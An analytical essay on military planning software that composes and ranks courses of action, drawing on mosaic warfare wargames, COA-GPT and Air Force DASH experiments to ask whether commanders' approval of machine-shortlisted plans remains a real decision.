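# Machine-made options and human choice in military command decisions

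## The claim, and the military planning it concerns

Military planning software can now assemble a plan from the forces available, score it against other plans and give a short list to a commander, who approves one. Armed forces call each candidate plan a course of action (COA). It specifies which forces do what, where, when and how. A decision-support system is software that analyses, recommends or ranks options while a person keeps the formal decision. One argument about these systems is that by the time the short list (the option set) appears, the software and its designers have already exercised much of the judgment that a commander's approval should supply.

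In a hypothetical case, a commander has to silence a coastal radar before dawn. She enters the task and marks the units she is willing to use. A minute later, three plans appear on her screen, each with a map, a list of forces and a score. She reads them, prefers the second and approves it.

She certainly made some decisions when she chose the task, held some units back and turned down two plans. But the software had already narrowed her options. It had tried only some combinations of drones, ships and missiles, and had thrown out most of those using a formula that weighed, say, the loss of a crewed aircraft against twenty minutes' delay. Somebody wrote that formula, perhaps years earlier and without a coastal radar in mind. Somebody also chose to show three plans instead of eight, and to print a score beside each. If the discarded plans included a slower one that put no crew at risk, she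 did not reject it, because she never saw it.

### Planning when people do all of it

U.S. Army staff planning is a useful baseline because its sequence is old and explicit. *Staff Organization and Operations*, an older Army manual for headquarters, lists seven steps: receipt of mission, mission analysis, course of action (COA) development, COA analysis, COA comparison, COA approval and orders production.

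When an order arrives from higher headquarters, the staff begins mission analysis. Officers work out what the order requires, what they know, what they are assuming and what limits they face. The commander then states an intent and gives guidance for the plans. In course of action (COA) development, the planners draft plans, usually two or three. In COA analysis, or wargaming, the staff plays through each plan move by move, with an intelligence officer acting for the enemy, and notes where it fails. Staff officers then compare the plans by scoring them against criteria such as speed, risk and simplicity, often in a weighted table, and agree on a recommendation. After a briefing, the commander approves a plan, alters it or sends the staff back to work. The staff then writes the orders.

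So the commander gives guidance at the start and approves a plan at the end, and other people do most of the work in between. In the Center for Army Lessons Learned's handbook *Military Decisionmaking Process*, the chapter on developing courses of action runs to twelve pages, the chapter on analysing them to twenty, and the chapter on approval to two. Page counts are a crude measure, but these fit the division of work. The commander does have access to the staff's work and reasoning. She can sit in on the wargame, and she can ask the major who dropped the northern route why he dropped it.

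Commanders do not always use that access. The U.S. Army published its 2023 handbook, *Military Decision-Making Process*, to reverse bad planning habits that had shown up in training exercises. The introduction stresses that the process needs the commander's involvement and warns staffs against treating it as a "check the box staff exercise". A commander can therefore sign a plan without making the decision, even in a headquarters with no planning software.

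### Kill chains and mosaic warfare

Many of the plans at issue are for strikes. A kill chain is the set of linked steps and systems that find a target, decide on it and strike it. *Mosaic Warfare* (Clark, Patt and Schramm, 2020), a study for a Washington defence institute, reduces the chain to three links: sense, decide and act. A fighter aircraft with its own radar, crew and missiles contains all three. Armed forces later split the chain between platforms, so that one finds the target and another fires, using connections that engineers fixed in advance. With a "kill web", planners can choose among many such connections before a mission starts.

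Mosaic warfare would let the connections change during the mission as well. The concept comes from the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds the Pentagon's more speculative technology. Mosaic warfare would replace some large, expensive units with many small ones, each with only one or two functions, and recombine them as needed. For example, Clark and colleagues suggest replacing three destroyers with a frigate and several unmanned vessels. People would set the tasks and say which forces they will make available, and software would assign those forces and propose courses of action.

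*Mosaic Warfare* (Jensen and Paschkewitz, 2019), an article that shares its main title with the study by Clark and colleagues, imagines a decision at the lowest level of command. A Marine team leader reviews options from a computer assistant called Athena and chooses three surveillance drones, two electronic attack systems and three explosive drones. Both accounts come from inside the project, because DARPA sponsored the study by Clark and colleagues and Paschkewitz managed it at DARPA. They are good evidence of what the designers intend, but weaker evidence that it would work.

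The concept needs software because the number of possible combinations is so large. Ten self-sufficient aircraft contain ten kill chains. If the same functions are split among ten sensors, ten command nodes and ten weapons, and any of them can work together, there are 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 chains. If the force must carry out three different tasks at once, and no unit serves twice, there are (10 × 9 × 8)³, or about 373 million, possible assignments. Real equipment does not connect so freely, and many of those assignments would be nearly identical, but there would still be too many for a staff to work through by hand or a commander to read. By the time a commander sees a composed plan, one that software assembles from separate sensors, command nodes and weapons, the software has already narrowed the options, and nobody in the headquarters has watched it do so.

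Mosaic warfare remains a design for a future force, but planning staffs already use other software to draft options. In *AI Is Being Misunderstood as a Breakthrough in Planning. It's Not*, Denzel (2026), a planner at U.S. Forces Japan, describes how his team used language models to draft and redraft a campaign plan. They mainly used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet through a military platform called Maven Smart System. An article in War on the Rocks on language models in an operational planning team also says they are most obviously useful for divergent thinking, the phase in which planners look for new ideas before they sort them. Drafting a campaign plan is very different from planning a strike before dawn, but in both the machine contributes early, while the options are still being developed.

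### The claim in parts

The literature is inconsistent on whether drafting options counts as part of deciding. Simonetti and Tripodi (2020), in *Automation and the Future of Command and Control*, use a model from the American air force colonel John Boyd, in which a commander repeatedly observes, orients, decides and acts. They expect machines to speed up observation, orientation and action, while the decision continues to need human judgment. Clark and colleagues describe the same cycle but include both developing a course of action and choosing one under "decide". On their reading, software that composes plans already does part of the phase that Simonetti and Tripodi reserve for people. Marine Corps doctrine, which Simonetti and Tripodi quote with approval, is closer to this second view, because it lists "the creative ability to devise a practical solution" among the things a decision-maker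 needs, and planning software takes over the work of devising solutions.

The claim that "the machine really decides" is too loose to test, and definitions will not settle it. It helps to break the claim into statements that could each turn out false.

1. Software determines which plans exist. This fails wherever commanders or their staffs regularly add plans of their own.
2. Software determines which plans survive to reach the commander. Political scientists call influence of this sort agenda-setting power. To test it, recover the discards and ask whether commanders would have picked any of them.
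3. Software determines how plans score, by a formula that says what counts and how much. The formula matters only if another defensible formula would have put a different plan on top.
4. Software determines how the plans look on the screen: their order, their wording, the numbers beside them. An experimenter can show the same plans in two ways to similar groups of officers and compare the choices.
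5. People rarely undo any of this. They seldom add a plan, change the task and run the program again, or refuse the whole list.
6. Approval may therefore be nominal: a formal yes from someone who lacked the alternatives, information, time or freedom to refuse for good reason.

The conclusion about approval depends heavily on the premise that people rarely undo the software's choices. If software shapes every list but commanders send back the bad ones, approval is still a decision, and the software is an aid that prepares options quickly and has some influence over them.

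An acceptance rate alone does not show how carefully a commander checks the software's plans. A commander who accepts 95 plans in 100 may be careless, or may be careful and have excellent software. Experiments on automation bias (relying on a machine's advice more than its accuracy warrants) therefore plant errors on purpose to see how people respond when the options are bad. The testimony from planning staffs is only suggestive. Denzel has seen staffs treat coherent machine recommendations as an acceptable substitute for a decision, but he does not say how often, and he is describing staffs, whose work comes before the commander's decision. Clark and colleagues report that players in their wargames mostly accepted the proposed plans without serious question, but the players were using a much simplified imitation of the software. They also expect real commanders to scrutinise recommendations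 closely at first and to accept them more readily as the software builds a record. Whether that planned reduction in checking is sensible depends on whether the record covers cases like the next one.

A commander's approval can be nominal even when the software is right and its plan is superb. Whether that matters depends on what makes a plan good. If the best plan is a fact that enough calculation would uncover, then accuracy is nearly all that matters, and human approval adds little except a check for faults. Denzel argues that in campaign planning an authority must assert which objective should prevail and which risk is worth running, and then answer for those choices; no amount of data contains them. If he is right, a formula that ranks the plans supplies its own priorities rather than finding the commander's, and she may not know what they are. His argument is strongest for campaigns,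 where objectives compete and nobody can prove a priority correct in advance. It is weaker for a narrow question such as which of two drones can reach the radar first.

### What changes when software replaces the staff

The most serious reply to the whole argument is that human staffs have always drafted the commander's options. Simonetti and Tripodi describe how general staffs grew more complex between the world wars, as armies had more information to process and commanders moved further from the fighting. A general of that period who approved one of three plans had not seen the ones his staff had already discarded. The numbered statements remain quite believable if "software" is replaced with "staff". Staff officers choose which plans to draft and which criteria to score, and a staff with a favourite can present it alongside two plans that it expects the commander to dislike. Denzel, despite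 his worries, concedes much of this. Campaign planners have long used models, intelligence estimates and colleagues who argue the enemy's side, and he holds that none of these removed the need for somebody to choose and be accountable.

If nothing else has changed, the old remedies of clear guidance, hard questions and a commander who takes part in the planning should still work. The argument therefore needs to identify a difference, and the sources point to more than one.

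Denzel focuses on the effort that planning takes. Staff work used to be slow, which forced planners to dwell on the difficult parts. A language model produces an orderly plan almost at once, with evenly weighted objectives and a task for everybody, and such a plan can look good enough to brief before anyone has settled what matters most. Denzel acknowledges that planners wanted balanced, defensible plans before the software existed, but they can now indulge that wish with almost no effort.

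Another difference is that junior commanders in the mosaic concept have no planning staff, so there is no major to ask about the northern route. Simonetti and Tripodi fear that senior leaders who can watch the whole battlefield may also feel able to bypass their qualified advisers. But Clark and colleagues argue that a junior commander with neither staff nor software could decide badly or fall back on habit and textbook tactics, which an enemy can predict. Three plans composed by the software would give her a wider choice than she would otherwise have, although the same program can narrow the options of a general who has a staff.

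A commander has usually had much the same training as her planners, so she can guess what they tend to overlook. That experience is little help with the software Clark and colleagues want, which would search combinations exhaustively and propose plans no human staff would normally consider. Some of these plans would have a lower chance of success on paper but might work because the enemy would not expect them. Clark and colleagues acknowledge that predictions from machine-learning models are hard to trace back to the input data, so they want the software to supply explanations.

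An episode from Denzel's own headquarters is a counterexample. His team asked language models to frame the role of U.S. Forces Japan, which combines military readiness, alliance management, policy and diplomacy. Each frame was tidy but failed in a different place, usually because it subordinated one role to another. Because new frames took little effort to produce, the planners generated several and studied where each one failed, which led them to discard them all. Rather than offer the commander a choice among the frames, they recommended that the command accept three separate roles, each with its own missions, and live with the inconsistency. This is a single case, told by a participant, but it shows that deference to the machine's options is not inevitable.

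Those planners had colleagues to argue with and time to compare failures, but a commander in the mosaic concept may have neither. If the plans do not match her intent, she can change her task orders and run the software again. Clark and colleagues count this among the concept's strengths, but they also note that each new round gives up some of the speed the software was meant to provide.

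## The mosaic warfare wargames: three plans from a simulated control system

The Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments (CSBA), which published the study by Clark and colleagues, tried out the mosaic concept in three wargames. To run them, the designers had to settle details that a concept paper can leave vague, such as what a commander types in, how many plans she gets back and what she can do if she dislikes all of them. Some of those details directly affect whether her approval counts as a decision.

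### From task order to orders

In the proposed process, the commander first works out an overall approach from her own strategy and her superiors' intent. She enters the tasks she wants done into a computer, along with an estimate of the enemy's size and effectiveness. The control system, the software that assigns forces and proposes plans, then identifies the units she can reach. Clark and colleagues expect the enemy to jam communications, so they let the working radio links determine who commands which units. The software leaves out units that are too hard to contact or that the tasks do not need, and it keeps the total small enough for one person to manage. She then picks the units she is willing to use from those that remain.

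The control system next requests a bid from each of those units on what it could contribute. A bid is better if the unit is close, fast, in good condition and likely to succeed. Clark and colleagues compare this to a ride-sharing app, which gives a trip to a nearby driver with a suitable car. The software builds kill chains from the bids, simulates them and proposes one or more COAs. Each COA specifies the units, tactics and movements for each task.

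The commander and any staff she has then check the proposals against her strategy and her superiors' orders. This review limits how many tasks she can run at once. Once she has chosen, staff officers send out the orders, although in a later version the control system would send them. Units report their results and any events she asked to hear about, such as the arrival of an unexpected enemy force.

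| Matter | The commander sets | The software or its designers set |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | What to do, where, when, in what order of priority and at what risk | Which kill chains to build for each task |
| Forces | Which of the reachable units are available | Which units count as reachable, and which unit does what |
| Enemy | Estimated size and effectiveness | How the simulation turns that estimate into a predicted result |
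| Tactics | Nothing directly | Tactics and movements for each group of units |
| Comparison | The final choice | How many plans to show and how to score them |

Clark and colleagues leave the choice of tasks to people. Software that decided what needed doing, wrote its own task orders and approved its own plan would be general AI, which they do not propose.

The simulation has to be fast, because a detailed model that takes minutes to run can't help with a decision due in seconds. The paper therefore suggests machine-learning models that compare a proposed plan with past actions by the same force or similar ones. This may work well for familiar tactics, but the models would have the fewest precedents for the unfamiliar plans that make the concept attractive.

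### The auction in the game

Nobody had a real control system, so CSBA built a simplified stand-in. Players typed orders giving each task's nature, context, priority, timing, risk tolerance and location. The stand-in auctioned the tasks to the available units in order of priority. It then offered three courses of action, each designed to carry out every task the players had ordered for that turn.

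Assigning drones to tasks in order of priority can considerably reduce the expected number of successes. Suppose a commander ranks a radar strike above a search for a missing crew and has two drones. Drone A has a 90 per cent chance of success against the radar and an 80 per cent chance in the search. Drone B has an 85 per cent chance against the radar and a 30 per cent chance in the search. If the radar strike is assigned first and goes to the best bidder, drone A gets the radar and drone B the search, for an expected 0.9 + 0.3 = 1.2 successes. Swapping the drones gives 0.85 + 0.8 = 1.65. Most commanders would probably give up five percentage points on the radar to gain fifty on the search. Clark and colleagues do not describe the auction in enough detail to tell whether the stand-in would have found the swap. If it did not, the players would have had to notice that this plan was missing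 from the screen.

### Teams, scenarios and a scripted enemy

CSBA set the games in about 2035. In the first, an American task force had to evacuate civilians from the Democratic Republic of Congo and support the government against forces trying to overthrow it. The second was about a regional power attacking its neighbours, and included a hostage rescue and a search for nuclear material. In the third and hardest, the task force had to weaken a network of radars, air defences and missiles in Tanzania and Kenya during a wider war around the Indian Ocean.

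Each game compared two American teams with forces of about equal overall capability. The traditional team had the forces the Pentagon already planned to buy, and its planners matched units to tasks themselves. The mosaic team had a command cell, which set the strategy and divided up the work, and three planning cells. Each planning cell had a third of the small mosaic units and used the stand-in control system.

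CSBA scripted the enemy's moves rather than having anyone play them, and the staff running the game judged whether to change the script in response to what the teams did. A turn covered everything a team wanted to do at once and represented between two and six hours. The staff worked out the results with a deterministic model, so the same plan would always produce the same outcome. CSBA could later rerun a turn to examine courses of action the players had not taken.

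CSBA also assumed that engineers had solved the concept's four main technical problems: supplying scattered units, keeping them in contact, and building the control system and the autonomous vehicles. The enemy could still jam communications in the games, but incompatible equipment never prevented friendly units from connecting.

### How players treated the plans

One hypothesis was that commanders and planners could come to trust the software's plans. Clark and colleagues report that players quickly accepted the control system and most of what it proposed. But they caution that players tended to accept the plans "without significant question or analysis" because the stand-in lacked the modelling of a real system and described each unit in extremely simple terms.

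This explanation is plausible but not very reassuring, because a player who knows little about how a plan would work has more reason to question it. Players' reactions also varied more than one would expect from the caveat. They often doubted plans with unfamiliar combinations of units and did not always approve them. Some asked for detailed descriptions that the stand-in could not supply. Clark and colleagues give no counts of acceptances, rejections or reruns, so it is hard to know which reaction was typical. They also do not describe any deliberately bad plans, which would have helped show whether players approved plans out of carelessness or because the software's plans were good.

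A team that rejected all three plans could not write its own. It had to change its task orders and run the system again. Clark and colleagues explain that players who assembled their own forces might fall back on predictable doctrine or habit, a worry they also have about unaided junior commanders. The rule also suits the game's subject, because a mosaic team that planned by hand would not have tested machine-composed plans.

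Players could still influence the next set of plans. Besides rewriting the tasks, they could change:

- the relative priority of the tasks
- the estimate of the enemy's size and effectiveness
- the preference for crewed or uncrewed forces
- the amount of surveillance and reconnaissance in each force package

Players learned how the system produced its results by changing these settings and watching the plans change, and Clark and colleagues think this strengthened the players' trust in it. This counts in favour of the design, because a commander who has seen that a higher estimate of the enemy produces a larger force knows something useful about the software, even if she cannot inspect its code.

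But this control is indirect. Suppose a player likes a plan but thinks it sends too few decoys against the radar. She cannot add decoys. She might get more by overstating her estimate of the enemy's strength, but that could distort the rest of the plan and would put an estimate nobody believed in the record. Because the rule forbade players to add plans, the games also give no evidence of how often commanders would do so if they could.

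CSBA gave each plan a figure of merit, a single unitless score, so that players could compare the three quickly. The score combined the force's effectiveness against the enemy with how well the plan met the criteria in the task orders. Clark and colleagues acknowledge that it was not a true measure of the force's capability, but teams focused on it when choosing a plan.

Combining the two measures can hide a choice the commander ought to make. If they counted equally, a plan that scored 90 for effectiveness and 60 for meeting her criteria would tie with one that scored 60 and 90, even though the first might beat the enemy by taking risks she had tried to rule out. Clark and colleagues list what goes into the score but do not give the formula or say whether the same score determined which three plans appeared. With a deterministic model, CSBA could have checked whether the plan with the highest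 score did best, and how the two unchosen plans would have fared. The published results do not include this comparison, which would have directly tested whether the score was worth the players' attention.

Players also considered the plans "85 percent solutions". They spent their time refining nearly complete plans, while the traditional team had to assign forces and work out how to use them. Clark and colleagues give this as one reason mosaic teams issued orders sooner and with less variation in planning time. The figure is the players' impression of how finished the plans were, not a measured success rate. Under the rerun rule, they could finish a plan only by adjusting the inputs, so it is unclear how much they really changed. It also matters what the other 15 percent was, since it could have been a detail such as the timing of a launch or the decision whether the target was worth the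 expected losses.

### What the results can support

The mosaic teams did better in the third game, which Clark and colleagues describe most fully. Both sides planned rapid, simultaneous attacks across the western Indian Ocean, but only the mosaic teams succeeded. They reached their objectives after two of the three phases, while the traditional team was still trying to destroy missile launchers in the third. The mosaic force lost more units, but most were small or uncrewed, and its losses cost less than a third as much as the traditional team's.

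It is hard to tell how much of this was due to the software, because the mosaic teams had different forces as well as a different way of planning. To separate the two effects, CSBA would also have needed to test a traditional force with planning software and a mosaic force without it. Clark and colleagues partly concede this when they suggest that the traditional team might have planned faster with a simulation tool, though its planners would still have had to build force packages by hand. The three planning cells also had more people in total than the traditional team, which may have let them plan more tasks. But Clark and colleagues point out that the traditional team's smaller size could also have helped it, since fewer people had to agree.

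In the third game, the traditional team narrowed the gap in the number of simultaneous actions, largely because returning players left more of the tactics to the commanders of crewed units and concentrated on the overall plan. Delegating to people therefore provided some of the speed that mosaic warfare seeks from software. But as losses mounted, the players had to return to tactical details, and their fifth turn took so long to plan that they had no time for a sixth.

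Another hypothesis was that mosaic forces would confuse the enemy by being more complex. CSBA measured complexity as the natural logarithm of the number of kill chains a force package could form. By that measure, ten self-sufficient aircraft score 2.3. Splitting the same functions among thirty units allows 1,000 chains and raises the score to 6.9. A force made of many small parts therefore tends to score higher almost by definition, and the mosaic force did. Clark and colleagues accept that the wargames could not test whether the extra complexity would slow an enemy commander, because the enemy was scripted.

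The lack of a live opponent also weakens the case for the rerun rule. Players were barred from writing their own plans because an enemy could predict those plans, but no enemy in these games was trying to. The worry that habit makes players predictable is reasonable, but the games didn't test it. A fair test would give every team a live opponent and let some teams write or edit plans while holding the others to the rule. If the teams that wrote their own plans lost more often because the opponent anticipated them, that would support the rule.

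### Later versions of the design

Clark continued this work at the Hudson Institute, another Washington think tank. *The Emergence of Decision-Centric Warfare* (2021) again has people set the tasks, constraints and priorities and choose the available forces, while software proposes plans. Its performance evidence comes from the CSBA games. Clark asks for more information about each plan, namely its likelihood of success and its effect on the enemy's remaining options. If the models are sound, a commander could learn more from those estimates than from a score without units. Clark does not discuss whether she could write her own plan.

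*Gaining Decision-Making Advantage through Force Design and Mission Integration*, by his Hudson colleague Walton, bases its command scheme on a diagram from the CSBA study and cites the study's games as evidence about the pace of operations. The Hudson Institute's *Advancing Decision-Centric Warfare* mainly discusses how commanders in the field could combine units in new ways, and illustrates this with a hypothetical scenario.

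Another Hudson Institute report, on command and communications, keeps human command and machine control but changes the goal of planning. Conventional planners choose the plan most likely to succeed and commit forces to it early. The report recommends keeping the commander's later options open while reducing the enemy's, which Walton describes as trading away some efficiency. A score for one turn's plan could easily miss the benefit of keeping options open. The software would need a different objective function, the formula it uses to score plans, and somebody would have to decide how much immediate success to give up for later options.

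The Hudson Institute also warns that an enemy could mislead a plan-building algorithm that learns without supervision. The enemy could use feints and probes to make certain plans appear to work, and the software would then favour those plans even though they would fail against a real defence. CSBA's rerun rule protects against commanders with predictable habits, but under that rule a commander who suspected that the software had learned to favour bad plans could only change her inputs and ask the same software for three more.

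## How planning software generates and shortlists courses of action

The designers of CSBA's wargames chose to give players three plans every time. Other planning programs reach a short list by broadly similar steps. The software turns the situation and the available actions into data, generates candidate plans, discards those that break a rule, simulates or scores the rest, removes near-duplicates and displays a few. Some designs skip or combine steps. The software can drop a plan at any point, and the commander will not know unless it is built to keep a record.

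### The size of the search

Suppose a coastal task force has 12 sensors, 6 command nodes and 10 weapons, and any of them can work together. A single task then has 12 × 6 × 10 = 720 possible kill chains. Four simultaneous tasks have 720⁴, or about 2.7 × 10¹¹, possible combinations if the planner ignores conflicts such as assigning the same missile to two tasks. If no unit can serve twice, the total falls to about 22 billion. A program that scored a million combinations a second would need about six hours to score them all, and varying routes or launch times would add more.

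The commander sees three of the 22 billion possible plans. Most of the 22 billion are poor or differ only in which of two identical drones flies first. If the good ones come down to five distinct ideas, three plans could cover most of them. It is therefore impossible to tell from the number of possible plans whether the software discarded a good idea.

### Where plans drop out

Some options are lost even before the program generates any plans, because it can combine only the actions in its library. If the library contains only "strike", "jam" and "move", no plan will include waiting a day, negotiating with the garrison or leaving the radar alone. Designers could add those options, but they would also have to give the simulation a way to estimate their results. That is hard for waiting, because its value depends on what the enemy does in the meantime.

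Park, Shim and Kim (2026), in *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System*, propose a South Korean design that would turn a higher headquarters' written order into a recommended plan. They leave out strategy because it involves diplomacy and politics. This is reasonable for their worked example, a battalion that has to take a hill and a road, since a battalion commander can rarely negotiate instead of carrying out the task. The omission would matter much more in a theatre headquarters. They also claim that current AI can generate all possible courses of action once it has the routes, enemy positions and friendly forces, but at best it could generate every combination of the data entered.

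Turning a battlefield into data also simplifies it. For large formations, Park and colleagues would put military symbols on a grid and give each unit an index of combat power. Gallitelli (2025) objects in *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process* that battles also depend on morale, cohesion and surprise, which planners struggle to measure. If the simulation represents an enemy battalion only by its weapons, a plan that relies on the enemy being exhausted gets no credit for it. Park and colleagues cite simulations of small units that do include values for leadership, morale and training, but someone has to supply those values, so a plan's rank may depend on a guess.

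The proposed system would also estimate where unseen enemy units might be. A generative model would place them on the map based on enemy doctrine and the terrain, and they would appear with dashed lines. The wargame would then use the completed map. If the simulation treats the dashed units as real, a plan that exploits a gap in the enemy line may lose because the model has placed units there.

Next, a feasibility check removes plans that exceed a limit on fuel, time or radio range. Suppose the ship with the safest approach to the radar would arrive eight minutes after dawn. A staff officer would probably mention it and ask whether dawn was a firm deadline. A program that treats dawn as a hard limit would discard the plan, and the commander would not learn that a safer option existed if she could accept an eight-minute delay. Designers could avoid this by having the program list plans that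 exceed only one limit by a small amount.

The simulation can remove good plans if it tests them against too few enemy responses. Park and colleagues would test each friendly plan against the enemy plan that their system considers most likely. Suppose the enemy has a 60 per cent chance of defending the coast and a 40 per cent chance of moving inland. Plan A succeeds 80 per cent of the time against a coastal defence and 20 per cent against a move inland, while plan B succeeds 65 per cent of the time against either. Plan A looks better if the simulation tests only the coastal defence, but its overall chance of success is 56 per cent, lower than plan B's 65 per cent.

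The highest-scoring plans often resemble one another, since swapping one drone for an identical one barely changes the score. To avoid showing near-duplicates, a program can select the best plan, then the best one that differs from it by some minimum amount, and so on. Someone has to define how that difference is measured. If the measure counts only the units involved, the program will treat two strikes along the same route with different aircraft as alternatives, but treat a plan that uses the same aircraft and pauses for an hour to let the radar crew surrender as a duplicate.

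An officer can also discard a plan after the software displays it. *Re-Envisioning Command and Control* (McDowell, Novoseller and colleagues, 2024), an Army Research Laboratory vision of future headquarters, describes a fictional officer whose software lists three plans in order of expected success. He analyses only the first two because their expected success rates are much higher than the third's. The scenario shows what the designers consider sensible use. Other staff in the same imagined headquarters have more freedom than CSBA's players had. A planner can sketch a change, move units on a virtual map or tell the program to fix part of a plan.

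### Auctions, search and language models

Planning programs generate candidate plans in different ways, and the method affects which plans they miss. One method is an auction, in which the commander posts tasks and units bid for them, as in the CSBA games. DARPA's Adapting Cross-Domain Kill-Webs programme also uses a market model, treating the commander's need as the demand and sensors and weapons from different armed services as the suppliers. Auctions are attractive when communications are poor because each unit can work out its bid without a complete picture of the force.

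However, an auction that takes bids from single units tends to undervalue combinations. A decoy destroys nothing, so its bid alone against a radar is worthless, even if it would double a missile's chance of getting through. The designers can let units bid in bundles, but the 28 units in the coastal example could form about 268 million bundles, so the program would have to ignore most of them. Units can also bid only on tasks that someone has posted.

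Search and optimisation methods look for the plan that scores highest on a formula. For a small enough problem, an exact method can prove that no other encoded plan scores higher, which neither an ordinary auction nor a language model can do. For larger problems, programs save time by dropping partial plans that look weak. This can remove a plan that starts badly on purpose, such as a withdrawal that draws the enemy out of its defences. Because these methods look for one best plan, the second and third plans on the list may be minor variants of the first unless the designers require them to differ.

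A language model drafts a plan by repeatedly choosing a likely next word, given the order and its training. It can propose actions that no designer put in a library, including waiting or negotiating. But likely words tend to produce familiar plans, and repeated requests often return the same idea in different words. Gallitelli lists predictable results among the unsolved problems of using AI in planning. Denzel's team generated varied frames in Japan, so the tendency is not absolute, but an officer who requests three plans and picks one would not see that range.

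Goecks and Waytowich (2024) built COA-GPT, an early program for generating courses of action, at the Army Research Laboratory. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo excerpts from military doctrine, a mission and a list of forces, and asked it for plans that a modified version of the video game StarCraft II could run. In the scenario, 16 friendly units had to cross a river, destroy an enemy force and seize an objective.

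The instructions allowed only two commands. A unit could move to a point and attack anything on the way, or it could engage a named enemy. Every friendly unit had to receive one of these commands and follow it until the battle ended or a new plan arrived. The doctrine excerpts mentioned area defence and retrograde, the Army's term for moving away from the enemy, but the program had no command to hold or withdraw. At most, the model could have imitated waiting by ordering a unit to attack towards the spot where it already stood. A language model can describe almost any plan, but translating its plans into these two commands removed much of that freedom.

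COA-GPT's plans scored higher on average than those of earlier machine-learning systems, and its best version came within 3.4 per cent of a human expert's average. COA-GPT also lost more friendly units than the other methods. Goecks and Waytowich suggest this was because it issued one set of commands at the start, while the human and the other systems could adjust throughout the battle. The enemy followed fixed patrols and defences, so the game did not show how the plans would fare against an opponent who adapted.

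COA-GPT's users could ask for changes in plain language, but CSBA's players could not. In the experiment, the researchers made the same two requests each time, first to send the aircraft against the enemy aircraft and then to split most of the ground force between two artillery targets. The plans followed both requests and scored better. Their scores also varied less, which Goecks and Waytowich treat as a sign that the plans differed less, because the game is mostly deterministic. This is weak evidence about variety, because each version of the system produced only five plans and two very different plans can earn the same score. The general instructions required alternatives to differ significantly, but the prompt in the experiment asked for one plan at a time, so the researchers did not test whether the model could produce a list of distinct options.

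Newer systems have moved from a video game to military planning. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) lists Defense Llama, a version of Meta's language model that Scale AI adapted for military planning in late 2024, and Thunderforge, which Scale AI, Anduril and Microsoft began in March 2025. Thunderforge generates courses of action and runs wargames for theatre-level planning, with pilot programs in the American commands for the Indo-Pacific and Europe. At that level, it matters much more whether a program can propose holding back or can only propose attacks.

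### The DASH experiments of 2025

The U.S. Air Force has compared people with planning software in a series called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). DASH-2, in the summer of 2025, tested the choice of a weapon for a known target, a much smaller job than planning a battalion's attack. Major General Robert Claude, who worked on the project, told reporters that people produced three courses of action in about 16 minutes and the software produced ten in about eight seconds (Breaking Defense, *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can*, 2025). The software therefore produced courses of action at 400 times the human rate.

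Claude added that not all of the software's plans would work. In his example, quoted in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, the software might propose a weapon with an infrared sensor without allowing for cloud. An officer could easily miss that error on a busy screen, because the weapon and the target would otherwise match.

The official account, Henley's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, is more favourable and reports that the software was about as accurate as the people. Both accounts can be true if the human crews also chose weapons that would not have worked. Henley adds that, in one case, changing one algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70 per cent to over 90 per cent, so a single flaw had made more than a fifth of the recommendations invalid. A flaw that wrongly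 rejected valid options could remove as many good recommendations, and an evaluator who saw only the remaining ones would not notice.

Two vendors' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or roughly 300 per problem. A person who spent ten seconds on each would need 50 minutes to read the solutions to one problem. Collins (2026), in *How the US Air Force Is Building AI Into Battle Management*, reports that the tools ranked their recommendations by the situation and the commander's intent. An operator with only a few minutes will in practice choose from the top of that ranking.

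In DASH-3, in September 2025, American, Canadian and British personnel had to produce fuller plans for tasks that included carrying out an airstrike, rerouting aircraft from a damaged base, investigating a strange electromagnetic signal and protecting a drifting Navy vessel. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that people took about 19 minutes, and that 48 per cent of their options were "viable and tactically valid". The tools took less than a minute, and 97 per cent of the best tool's plans met the same standard.

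Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* attributes the evaluation simply to the Air Force. Neither account names the judges, gives their criteria or reports whether they knew which plans came from software, so it is hard to know what counted as passing. These details could change the result, particularly for plans that would work only with a small correction.

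The comparison also pits the best tool against typical human crews. Seven teams built tools for DASH-3, but Henley gives no separate rates for the other six tools or for the best human crew. Suppose the seven tools had scored 97, 80, 70, 60, 50, 40 and 30 per cent. The headline result would be the same, but the tools' average would be 61 per cent, only modestly above the crews. The best score still matters because the Air Force can buy the best tool. But part of the winner's lead in a single contest may be luck, so the Air Force would need to test the tool again on new problems.

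Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the experiment, gave Breaking Defense several other reasons for caution. The scenarios deliberately took people outside their normal training, and one participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no electronic warfare experience. People and software received the same 20 or so pages of background, but the company behind the winning tool had converted all of it into a form its program could use. Ohlund also said the best tools had an advantage because they did not forget or misremember the material, as people did under pressure.

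The DASH-3 simulation could not fully represent weather, so staff announced effects such as airfield closures manually. A score of 97 per cent is therefore weak evidence that the tools had learned to reject the infrared weapon on a cloudy day.

Even if every plan on a list were viable, the list might not contain the best one. For example, a crew might write four plans, of which two would work, an airstrike and a cyberattack. A program might write 100 plans, of which 97 would work, all of them airstrikes from the south. The program's viability rate is 97 percent and the crew's is 50 percent, but the crew has given the commander more of a choice. Ohlund does expect software to widen the range of options. In his example, a bomber could approach from several directions, each with its own risks and need for support, and a program can work through all of them while a tired crew might stop at two.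 The published viability figures do not measure that benefit.

The participants did not treat the output as finished. First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who began as a sceptic, described some of the results as "about 80% solutions" and a good place to start. Her account suggests that at least some operators improved the plans, which counts against the idea that people simply approve what the software produces. But starting from a draft can also keep people close to its approach, and the reported results of DASH-3 do not include how far the final plans differed from the drafts.

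### Chained tools in 2026

In May 2026, the Air Force linked several tools in an experiment called MASH, the Multi-Decision Advantage Sprint. *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* (Henley, 2026) describes how one tool recommended actions against a target and the next ranked the capabilities that could carry out each action. A third added supporting forces to these pairs of actions and capabilities, such as forces needed along the way, to make complete courses of action.

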